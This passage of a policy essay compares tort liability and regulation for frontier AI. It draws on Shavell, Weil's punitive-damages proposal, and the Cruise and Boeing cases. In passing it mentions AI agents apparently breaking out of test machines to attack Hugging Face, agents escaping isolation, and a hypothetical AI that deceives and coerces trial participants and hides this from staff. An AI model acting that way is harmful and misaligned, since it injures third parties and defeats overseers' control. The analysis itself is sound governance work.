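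Developers would still get more protection from a court than Anthropic got from the Commerce Department in June. Lutnick's letter took two models offline within hours, without a hearing or detailed evidence. A judge would have to show Anthropic the evidence, hear its response and explain the decision clearly enough for an appeals court to review it in order to freeze the same models for more than a brief period.

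## When prevention works better than damages

If a developer had to pay in full for every harm it caused, it would have as much reason to prevent harm as society does, and nobody would need to order it to be careful. Restrictions are useful mainly where developers would not have to pay in full. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, identified four factors that determine whether damages or regulation controls a risk better. He also modeled the choice mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Journals published versions of both papers in 1984.

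Shavell uses "regulation" to mean a safety standard that a company must meet before it may carry on an activity. The nearest equivalent for AI is a condition on training or releasing a model. A halt is harsher, and an authority might use it against a developer that fails to meet the standard, or when nobody yet knows what the standard should be.

### Shavell's four factors

Whether prevention works better than damages depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run.

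Damages let the company decide how careful to be, so they work best when the company knows more than an official could. Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a back garden, where no agency could know how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. Regulation works better if the danger is common knowledge, as when someone drives explosives through a tunnel, or if judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that companies may lack.

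Frontier developers have the logs, the weights and far more engineers than the EU's small evaluation unit. This advantage favours damages, but developers often lack information too. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. A government may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as how foreign intelligence services use the developer's models.

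Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. This is a serious weakness if, as he says, nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe.

Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the accident. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power, which a large developer can afford, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a more destructive virus.

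Even a rich company can ignore harm if nobody will sue over it. In the earlier example, isolating the test machines cost $1 million a year and reduced expected damages by $2 million. If victims sued successfully only 40% of the time, isolation would save the developer $800,000 a year, less than its $1 million cost. Shavell expects this problem where harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or affects many people slightly.

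Lawsuits cannot address some harms. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would make Meta pay for those injuries, so he accepts that direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

Shavell sees lower administrative costs as an underlying advantage of damages, because courts have work to do only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to check companies even if nothing goes wrong. This advantage is large for the many small risks of everyday life, but it matters less for frontier AI because only a few companies train the most capable models.

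| Factor | A break-in like the one at Hugging Face | A catastrophe costing trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Favours damages | Favours damages slightly, since developers have no experience of one either |
| Ability to pay | Favours damages | Strongly favours regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Favours damages if the victim can identify the developer | Favours regulation if the cause is hard to trace |
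| Administrative cost | Favours damages | Makes little difference |

Shavell thought societies had been broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI creates both kinds of risk, sometimes in the same test.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Shavell's model shows how this weakens its incentive to be careful. Let *x* be the developer's yearly spending on safety, *p(x)* the probability of harm at that level of spending, *h* the size of the harm, and *w* the assets that claimants could reach. If the developer is strictly liable and victims always sue, then:

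- the developer minimises *x + p(x) · min(h, w)*, where *min(h, w)* is the smaller of the two amounts;
- society would want it to minimise *x + p(x) · h*.

The two expressions are the same as long as the developer can pay for the whole harm. Shavell's version also multiplies the damages by the chance of a lawsuit, which is 100% here.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the developer has $200 billion, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut the annual risk from 0.10% to 0.02%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

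| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $2 trillion | $200 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $400 million | $40 million |
| Yearly saving | $1.6 billion | $160 million |

A developer declines a precaution that costs $1 billion and would gain society $1.6 billion, because the developer itself would save only $160 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $1.25 trillion at stake.

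Once the harm exceeds $200 billion, its size makes no difference to this developer. An essay in Noema explains that a bankrupt company has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. A developer with a very high market value may not be able to pay much more, because that value depends on expected profits and could collapse after a disaster. A large parent company could pay more, unless it keeps its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair.

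One proposal would make other developers pay the damages that a bankrupt developer cannot. This *shared residual liability* is modeled on US insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover claims against a failed insurer. According to Oxford Law Blogs, sharing the cost would encourage frontier developers to monitor each other.

With five developers worth $200 billion each, $1 trillion would be at stake. The precaution would then save the group $800 million a year, still less than its $1 billion cost. The developer that has to take the precaution would save only $160 million of that, so the other four would have to pressure it or contribute to the cost. Competitors who guard their research from each other may find that hard to arrange.

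In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout lists reasons besides limited assets why developers spend too little on safety, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and the ease with which competitors can benefit from one company's safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours insurance as a solution, but these pressures would exist without insurance. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil likewise accepts that liability alone does not solve the safety research problem, and suggests prizes and subsidies.

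### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still pay. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would make the developer pay *punitive damages* for that risk, on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

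In the earlier calculation, society's saving exceeded the developer's by $1.44 billion a year. Suppose the developer also has a 10% yearly chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause, and the precaution would cut this to 2%. If a court added $18 billion to the damages for each such accident, the precaution would save the developer another 0.08 × $18 billion = $1.44 billion a year. The developer's total saving would then be at least $1.6 billion, so it would pay the $1 billion for the precaution.

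*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for a claimant's punitive damages as *N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*.

- *N* is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that is too large to compensate. In the example it is 0.10% of the $1.8 trillion that the developer could not pay, or $1.8 billion.
- *CP/CT* is the claimant's compensation divided by all the compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause. A single claimant whose accident had a 10% chance of happening gets a ratio of 10.
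- *EP/EA* adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is connected with the larger danger. *EP* measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce that injury. If all possible injuries are equally good warnings, the ratio is 1.

Multiplying these gives $18 billion, the same figure as before.

US law is a serious obstacle. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove after an AI accident. Someone suing over a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in might do so by citing OpenAI's earlier warnings, but the victim of an unexpected first failure probably could not. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement to prove malice or recklessness.

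The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If an accident caused $100 million of damage, a punitive award of $18 billion would be 180 times the compensation. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also forbids juries to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include most victims of a future catastrophe.

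Weil can point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and a court may be less willing to consider possible harm when a developer merely misjudged its model.

The proposal also works only if smaller accidents happen often enough. If their yearly probability were only 0.5%, and the precaution cut it to 0.1%, the court would have to add $360 billion in punitive damages per accident, more than the developer owns. With these figures, punitive damages can fully make up for the missing incentive only if smaller accidents are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no smaller accidents beforehand. Weil concedes that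 his mechanism fails in that case, though he sees no strong reason to expect such a model.

A warning must also lead the victim to sue, and Hugging Face has not. The prospect of $18 billion would encourage victims to sue, but it would also give developers a reason to hide accidents or settle them quietly.

Developers might respond by preventing only the smaller accidents that serve as warnings. Suppose a $100 million filter cut the risk of these accidents from 10% to 2% but left the catastrophic risk at 0.10%. It would save the developer $1.44 billion a year in punitive damages. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely the accident and the catastrophic risk are linked. *EP* measures this link, but jurors would have to estimate it without ever having seen the catastrophe.

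Jurors would also need to know the probability of the catastrophe. If they thought it was 0.01% instead of 0.10%, they would add $1.8 billion to the award instead of $18 billion, and the developer would again leave out the precaution. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate and has to make it before anyone has seen how the system fails. He is right that a jury would have more evidence, but it would decide too late to affect the precautions taken before the first accident, unless the developer had predicted the award.

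Insurance does not remove these difficulties. California, for example, does not let insurers cover punitive damages. Without that coverage, a small developer that could not pay $18 billion itself would be judgment-proof for the warning as well as the catastrophe. Harvard College (2026) describes Weil's more recent framework, which combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could cover risks of such uncertain size.

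Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability, even for ordinary injuries, could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, because it can greatly increase the cost of insuring them. If it prevented $10 of harm per person each year but added $15 to that cost, each person would lose $5 a year. This is a reason to be careful about strict liability for everyday AI products, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that nobody can insure against anyway.

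### Applying the same test to a halt

A halt works even if the developer has no money to pay damages, but it has to be worth its cost. Suppose a six-month halt costs the developer, its customers and everyone else who would have benefited a total of $950 million. The halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a $2 trillion harm by more than $950 million ÷ $2 trillion, or 0.0475 percentage points.

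At a steady risk of 0.10% a year, six months of activity carries a risk of about 0.05%. A perfect six-month halt would therefore prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, for a net gain of only $50 million. Requiring the $1 billion precaution would produce a net gain of $600 million a year and let the work continue. A halt makes more sense when the danger is clear but nobody has found the precaution yet, or when the developer refuses to take it.

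Even the gain of $50 million depends on the halt removing the risk. If the developer restarts with an equally dangerous model and runs it six months longer than planned, the halt has only postponed the danger. The halt does more good if engineers use the time to fix the fault, because the benefit then continues after the restart.

Work may also move abroad. If foreign developers took over the work and a tenth of the risk, the halt would prevent $900 million of expected loss instead of $1 billion, which is less than its $950 million cost. With these numbers, the halt is worthwhile only if no more than 5% of the risk moves abroad. Halting all leading developers at once would reduce that problem only if the halt covered the countries where the work could move.

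Weil warns that strict liability could push AI development to countries without it, and that victims may be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets where they live. A regulator can at least forbid such a developer from offering its model in the country, but a ban does little to stop the use of published weights or an attack launched from abroad.

The regulator also has to stop the right company. Suppose it suspects that a developer's work carries the 0.10% yearly risk, but the work may be harmless. Halting the work has an expected benefit of $1 billion if the suspicion is correct and none if it is wrong. The halt therefore justifies a cost of $950 million only if the regulator is more than 95% sure. If the suspected risk were 1% a year, the benefit would be $10 billion, and the regulator would need to be only 9.5% sure.

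The best reason to prefer damages for moderate risks is that, as Weil argues, liability works without anyone first settling disputes about how likely the harm is. But a developer that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe has little reason to act on what it knows about the risk.

Regulators may also have the wrong incentives. Companies can lobby an agency until it serves their interests, a problem known as *regulatory capture*. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are less exposed to capture because many judges in different states decide tort cases, although companies also lobby legislatures to change tort law. Officials can also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but few people would notice a medicine that a halt had delayed.

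### Why a standard and damages can be better than either alone

Shavell modeled when it makes sense to use both regulation and liability. He assumes that companies care only about expected costs and can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each knows its own potential harm, but the regulator knows only how harm is distributed among them, so it has to set one standard for all.

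Under regulation alone, the best standard requires the level of care that would suit a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. Under damages alone, more dangerous companies spend more than safer ones, but any company spends too little if it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

If the law uses both a safety standard and liability for damages, the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires because they fear paying damages. The regulator can then lower the standard and spare the safer companies some unnecessary expense. Shavell illustrates this with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the law used only a standard, the best one would require each company to spend $86.12 on care.

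| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard when used with damages | Companies that do only the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Damages | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Damages | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, the threat of damages is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so adding liability does not improve prevention. Victims might still receive some compensation, but the model is only about reducing the cost of accidents and care.

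A developer with $200 billion that risks a $2 trillion catastrophe is much more like the companies in the last row. A regulator should therefore not lower its standard for that danger in the hope that liability will make up for the weaker standard. Liability can do much more to help prevent a break-in that costs $50 million, because the developer can pay those damages in full.

Shavell also considers what happens if the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't. He splits the harm into a part that only the company knows and a part, common to all companies, that only the regulator knows. The common part is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and companies, not knowing which, assume the average of $10,000. If companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside damages is $70 when the common part is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. When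 it is $0, it is best to set no standard, because companies are already too careful.

For AI, the common part might be how much any highly capable system helps criminals. If government testers found that such systems help far more than developers believed, the regulator would have grounds for a strict standard, even if it knew little about each developer's systems. If the testers found that developers had overestimated the danger, the same reasoning would support a looser standard or none. In the model, the regulator cannot tell companies what it knows. That assumption fits classified intelligence better than test results the regulator could publish.

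Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that victims always sue and companies can always pay. The problem in their model is that companies do not know how much care a court will demand in a negligence case.

Suppose the best level of care costs a developer $10 million a year and leaves expected accident losses of $20 million. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would still find it careless, so it expects to pay $10 million in damages.

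- If courts are fairly predictable, spending $1 million more might cut that chance to 5%. It reduces accident losses by only $500,000, which is a waste for society, but the developer's expected damages fall to about $1 million. It spends too much.
- If courts are very unpredictable, spending $1 million less might raise the chance only to 51%. Accident losses rise by $1.2 million, which is bad for society, but expected damages rise by only about $800,000. The developer spends too little.

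A minimum standard helps the second developer, because it knows that no court will accept less, but makes things worse for the first, which is already too careful. Kolstad and colleagues show that when a standard helps, it should usually be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of damages pushes the company above the minimum. They give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty about what courts would require. There is similar uncertainty today about what courts would require of frontier AI developers.

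Their proof has a gap because the damages a company pays when a court finds it liable may differ from the average across all accidents, as Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) observed in a comment of the same title. The proof works if courts award the damages expected beforehand instead of the actual loss, and if the probability of an accident does not depend on the facts that make the court's view uncertain. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because courts normally award the actual loss, and the evidence that makes a judge demand more care after an accident may also show that the accident was more likely than anyone thought.

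*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a different reason for using both. When money cannot fully make up for a harm, such as death or serious injury, negligence liability alone leads to inefficient results if potential victims can change how exposed they are to the risk. Parents can limit a child's use of a chatbot, for example, but Hugging Face had little control over its exposure to OpenAI's tests.

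None of these economic models was designed for AI, and there are too few AI accidents and court judgments to test them on frontier developers. They also assume that each company poses one kind of danger, while a single cyber test can lead to a break-in that causes little loss or, in theory, to a disaster. Better isolation would reduce both risks, so the fear of ordinary damages may lead a company to take some precautions that also protect against disaster.

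The right standard therefore depends on what it is meant to prevent. For break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, a regulator could require basic isolation of test machines and leave further precautions to developers, who know their own tests and can pay for the damage. For precautions that matter only in preventing a catastrophe, such as protecting the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, the standard should be as high as the danger justifies.

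## One accident, several proceedings: Cruise and Boeing

In Shavell's models, a safety standard and damages operate together. A serious accident often triggers both, along with fines and sometimes a prosecution. Two transport cases are nearly over. In one, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. In the other, 346 people died when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

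### The suspension of Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024) reports that the car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over without detecting her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she was seriously injured.

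Cruise needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars. Its staff met DMV officials the day after the accident. The DMV says that Cruise's staff did not disclose the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It got the rest of the video only after that, according to The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the officials the full video.

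On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can do this when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and that a suspension has no set length. The DMV objected both to the manoeuvre, which may have worsened the woman's injuries, and to Cruise's silence, which the department said had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. On this reasoning, withholding evidence creates a risk because the regulator can't tell which cars to stop.

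The DMV did not have to work out how much of the injury was the first driver's fault. That question would have been central to a damages trial, since Cruise's car did not cause the original collision.

Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and a month after the accident it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash*. Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits and continued operating in San Francisco. The DMV had evidence against only one company's cars and conduct, so it avoided the problem that defeated the drilling moratorium in *Hornbeck*.

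### What Cruise paid, and for what

| Date | Proceeding | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspension | Is it safe for the cars to continue? | Cruise loses its driverless permits until it satisfies the DMV |
| May 2024 (press reports) | The injured woman's claim | How much does Cruise owe her? | A settlement of $8 million to $12 million |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission penalty | Did Cruise withhold information from the commission? | $112,500 |
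| 30 September 2024 | Federal consent order | Were Cruise's crash reports complete? | $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal criminal charge | Did Cruise file a false record to influence an investigation? | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

The utilities commission appears separately because it shares responsibility for driverless taxis with the DMV (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, and it added the missing facts only the following month, according to *Products Liability Law Reporter*. The correction did not cure the breach, and under the consent order Cruise also had to submit regular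 reports on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter (*Transport Topics*, "Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash").

Neither NHTSA's penalty nor the criminal charge required showing that anyone had designed the car badly. Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the offence and entered a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which prosecutors file a charge but later drop it if the company keeps its promises.

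Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, however, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence the investigation. Because the firm was working for Cruise, its milder finding deserves less weight than the admission. The firm's inquiry still helped Cruise, because officials cited it, along with the offer to cooperate, when they explained the agreement (Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

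The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a fifth of the reported settlement. Neither amount was large for a company of GM's size. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more, since it could no longer run a driverless taxi service in the city where it had built its business. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and it later laid off about a quarter of its staff.

On 10 December 2024, less than four weeks after the criminal agreement, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. No authority ordered Cruise to close, and although the accident may have hastened GM's decision, GM might have given up the business anyway.

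### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 on board. Investigators found that a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, according to Arab News' *US jury awards $49.5M to the family of a woman killed*.

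The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had much less evidence in the first days after the second crash. On 12 March it said it saw no basis for grounding the plane, although several other countries had already done so. It grounded the plane the next day. Its emergency order cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite data on the flight path, which suggested that the two accidents were similar. This was enough to justify grounding the whole fleet because every 737 MAX shared the same design.

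The grounding lasted 20 months. When the FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020, it required airlines to do several things before they could fly a MAX with passengers again:

- install software that compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can push the nose down;
- reroute some of the wiring and test the sensors;
- make a test flight with each plane;
- give pilots new training, including time in a simulator.

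The FAA also decided to inspect every newly built MAX itself before certifying it, a task it had partly delegated to Boeing. All these conditions concerned the danger, and an inspector could check each one without knowing who at Boeing was to blame. Ethiopia published its final accident report in December 2022, two years after the FAA had let the plane fly again.

### The fraud case against Boeing

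In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but not with causing the deaths. The alleged victim was the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much extra training pilots need for a new version of a plane. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the group about MCAS and that the group therefore based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information.

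Boeing avoided a trial with a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021 and, after breaking it, with a second agreement in 2025.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | a further $243.6 million |
| Crash victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | no fixed sum | at least $455 million |
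| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

About 70% of the $2.5 billion cost reported in 2021 headlines was compensation for Boeing's own customers, and less than 10% was punishment. The 2025 total may not all be new spending, because Boeing was allowed to count safety spending from July 2024, ten months before it signed the agreement.

Prosecutors also based the penalty on the deception. Boeing had estimated that simulator training for MAX pilots would cost $243.6 million, and prosecutors treated that amount as Boeing's gain from misleading the FAA. They set the maximum fine at twice the gain, or $487.2 million, which is what Boeing has paid under the two agreements combined. The families objected to the calculation, which did not take into account the number of deaths.

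The first agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Writing in Reason (2026), a lawyer for the families treats the accident as proof that Boeing had not kept its promises. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement, concluding that it had failed to extend its anti-fraud programme sufficiently to manufacturing and quality. For example, Boeing knew that doing assembly steps out of order could produce unsafe planes, but senior executives prioritised moving aircraft through the factory.

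What followed took two more years:

1. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas, rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave him too little say over the monitor who would supervise the company.
2. He set a trial for 23 June 2025. Prosecutors reached the new agreement in May, and he cancelled the trial on 2 June.
3. On 6 November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the government's request. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he had no power to refuse because he disagreed with the prosecutors (FlightGlobal).
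4. The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' challenge in March 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. It refused a rehearing in May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

The new agreement replaced the independent monitor with a compliance consultant whom Boeing chooses (Fortune, 2025). If Boeing breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring the charge again.

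Boeing admitted to fraud, but no jury ever decided whether the company had committed it. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, of deceiving the FAA's evaluators and Boeing's customers. The verdict doesn't directly contradict the company's admission, since jurors may only have had a reasonable doubt about Forkner's guilt, but no individual has been convicted of the fraud.

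The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Boeing of misleading investors as well, through public statements it made about the MAX after the crashes. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the claim in September 2022, without admitting or denying it.

### What the families could win in court

Dozens of families sued Boeing, and nearly all settled on confidential terms. Because Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the few juries that heard these cases had to decide only how much compensation to award. In the trial over the death of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old aid worker, Boeing's lawyer told the court that he agreed her family should receive substantial compensation and disputed only the amount (Blick's *Crash d'Ethiopian, Boeing condamné à 29 millions de dollars*).

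There have been three verdicts: $28.45 million for the family of Shikha Garg in November 2025, $49.5 million for Stumo's family in May 2026, and $29 million for the family of Michael Ryan in August 2026. According to Blick, two suits over the Ethiopian crash then remained, and the last Lion Air case had settled in February.

The criminal agreements compensate families differently. Each victim's estate gets an equal share of the $444.5 million fund, about $1.28 million, regardless of what the person earned or how many children they had. With such a fund, families don't have to prove their individual losses, but the payments can't reflect those losses. Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing may not use a payment from the fund to block another lawful claim, so a family can take its share and still sue.

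Besides speeding up the case, accepting liability helped Boeing because jurors who only assess a loss need to hear little about which managers knew what. Stumo's family also sought punitive damages, which would have made Boeing's conduct relevant, but the judge dismissed that claim during the trial. The family's lawyers planned to appeal, according to the Miami Herald.

### How the proceedings affected each other

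The clearest example of their independence is the case of Naoise Connolly Ryan, Michael Ryan's widow. She was the lead petitioner in the attempt to overturn the criminal agreement, which failed for good in June 2026. Eight weeks later, a Chicago jury awarded her family $29 million (The Straits Times' *US jury awards $37.1 million damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*). The end of the prosecution did not affect what Boeing owed her. The FAA did not wait for the prosecution either, and lifted the grounding before prosecutors filed their charge.

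Evidence did pass between the proceedings. The DMV learned from another agency what Cruise had left out. Boeing signed a statement of facts in the criminal case and promised not to contradict it in any other litigation, so claimants don't have to prove those facts again. In October 2022 O'Connor ruled that the fraud had directly and proximately harmed the crash victims. He made that finding to decide whether their relatives had rights in the criminal case, but it is close to what a civil claimant must show about causation.

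Those rights turned out to be weak. The Justice Department had wrongly told a representative of the families in 2020 that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it negotiated the first agreement without them. O'Connor held that this violated their right to be consulted, but he left the agreement in place. Crime victims can object to a settlement but cannot block it, whereas civil claimants can refuse to settle, as Ryan's family did.

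One proceeding can also make another more lenient. Prosecutors explained that they would drop the charge because of Boeing's improvements and the FAA's commitment to watch the company more closely. An effective regulator may well make a monitor unnecessary, but Boeing had admitted deceiving the FAA, and the agency's ordinary supervision had not prevented the door plug accident. If each authority scrutinizes a company less because another is watching, the company may get less scrutiny than the number of proceedings suggests.

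Three authorities penalised Cruise for much the same omission, which US rules on double punishment seldom prevent. The sums were small enough that the overlap hardly mattered, but a developer facing several fines based on turnover would have more reason to complain.

### What a frontier developer lacks

Cruise needed a permit and the 737 MAX needed certification, so the DMV and the FAA already had a legal basis for stopping them. Boeing must also obtain an airworthiness certificate for each MAX before delivering it to a US customer, so the FAA can refuse individual planes. A frontier developer needs no such permission in the United States or the EU, so Lutnick had to rely on export law to stop Anthropic's models.

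The machines were also easy to identify. Witnesses could see a Cruise car, and an airliner carries a registration number and flight recorders. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not tell whose model had attacked it. Once identified, however, a developer can withdraw its model more easily than Cruise could recall 950 cars, unless it has published the weights.

The third difference is that the victims of AI harms cannot always be counted. Each estate could receive an equal share because the number of deaths, 346, was known. Some AI harms also have countable victims, such as the people whose deaths led to the chatbot suits or a company whose server was hacked. But a fund for people whom a model had misled about an election would have no list of victims to start from.

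Engineers could also identify what was wrong with the MAX and check that they had fixed it. After an AI agent escapes, an inspector can test whether the machine it ran on is now isolated. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether the model would still try to escape, so a regulator would find it harder to write conditions for a restart.

Duties to report accidents carry over better to AI. California's frontier AI law normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that left out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise did, could face a penalty even if nobody could explain the model's behaviour. But its definition of an incident mostly covers death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report a break-in that caused only repair costs.

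Both companies could also pay for the harm they caused. The two crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*, and it stayed in business, while Cruise had GM's financial backing. Their cases therefore don't show what happens to victims when the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

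## Joining the two: compliance, immunity and compulsory insurance

The Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX before either crash, but Boeing still had to compensate the victims' families. Few people would object, since Boeing had misled the agency. Whether a company should pay is harder to decide when it has told its regulator everything, met every requirement and still injured somebody.

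Suppose a regulator sets rules for how frontier developers isolate the machines on which they test AI agents. One developer follows the rules exactly, but its agents escape and do $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues, the law can treat the developer's compliance in four ways.

| Effect of compliance | What happens to the hospital's claim | Who decides how much care was enough |
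|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The hospital can win even though the developer followed the rules | Nobody, if liability is strict |
| Evidence of care | The developer can point to the rules, and the hospital can argue that a careful developer would have done more | A judge or jury |
| Full defence | The hospital loses once the developer proves that it complied | The regulator |
| Pre-emption | The hospital has no claim under state law | Congress, or a federal agency acting under a statute |

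Compliance is usually irrelevant under strict liability. A demolition company with a valid permit for its explosives still has to pay for a neighbour's collapsed wall.

In negligence and design-defect cases, US courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care but not conclusive proof, because a regulator's standard is usually only a minimum. Following industry practice may not be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. This matters for AI because early safety standards often copy what the leading companies already do.

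Full defences are rarer. A 1995 Michigan law protected drug makers from product liability claims if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had withheld information from the agency or bribed an official. The legislature voted to repeal this protection in 2023.

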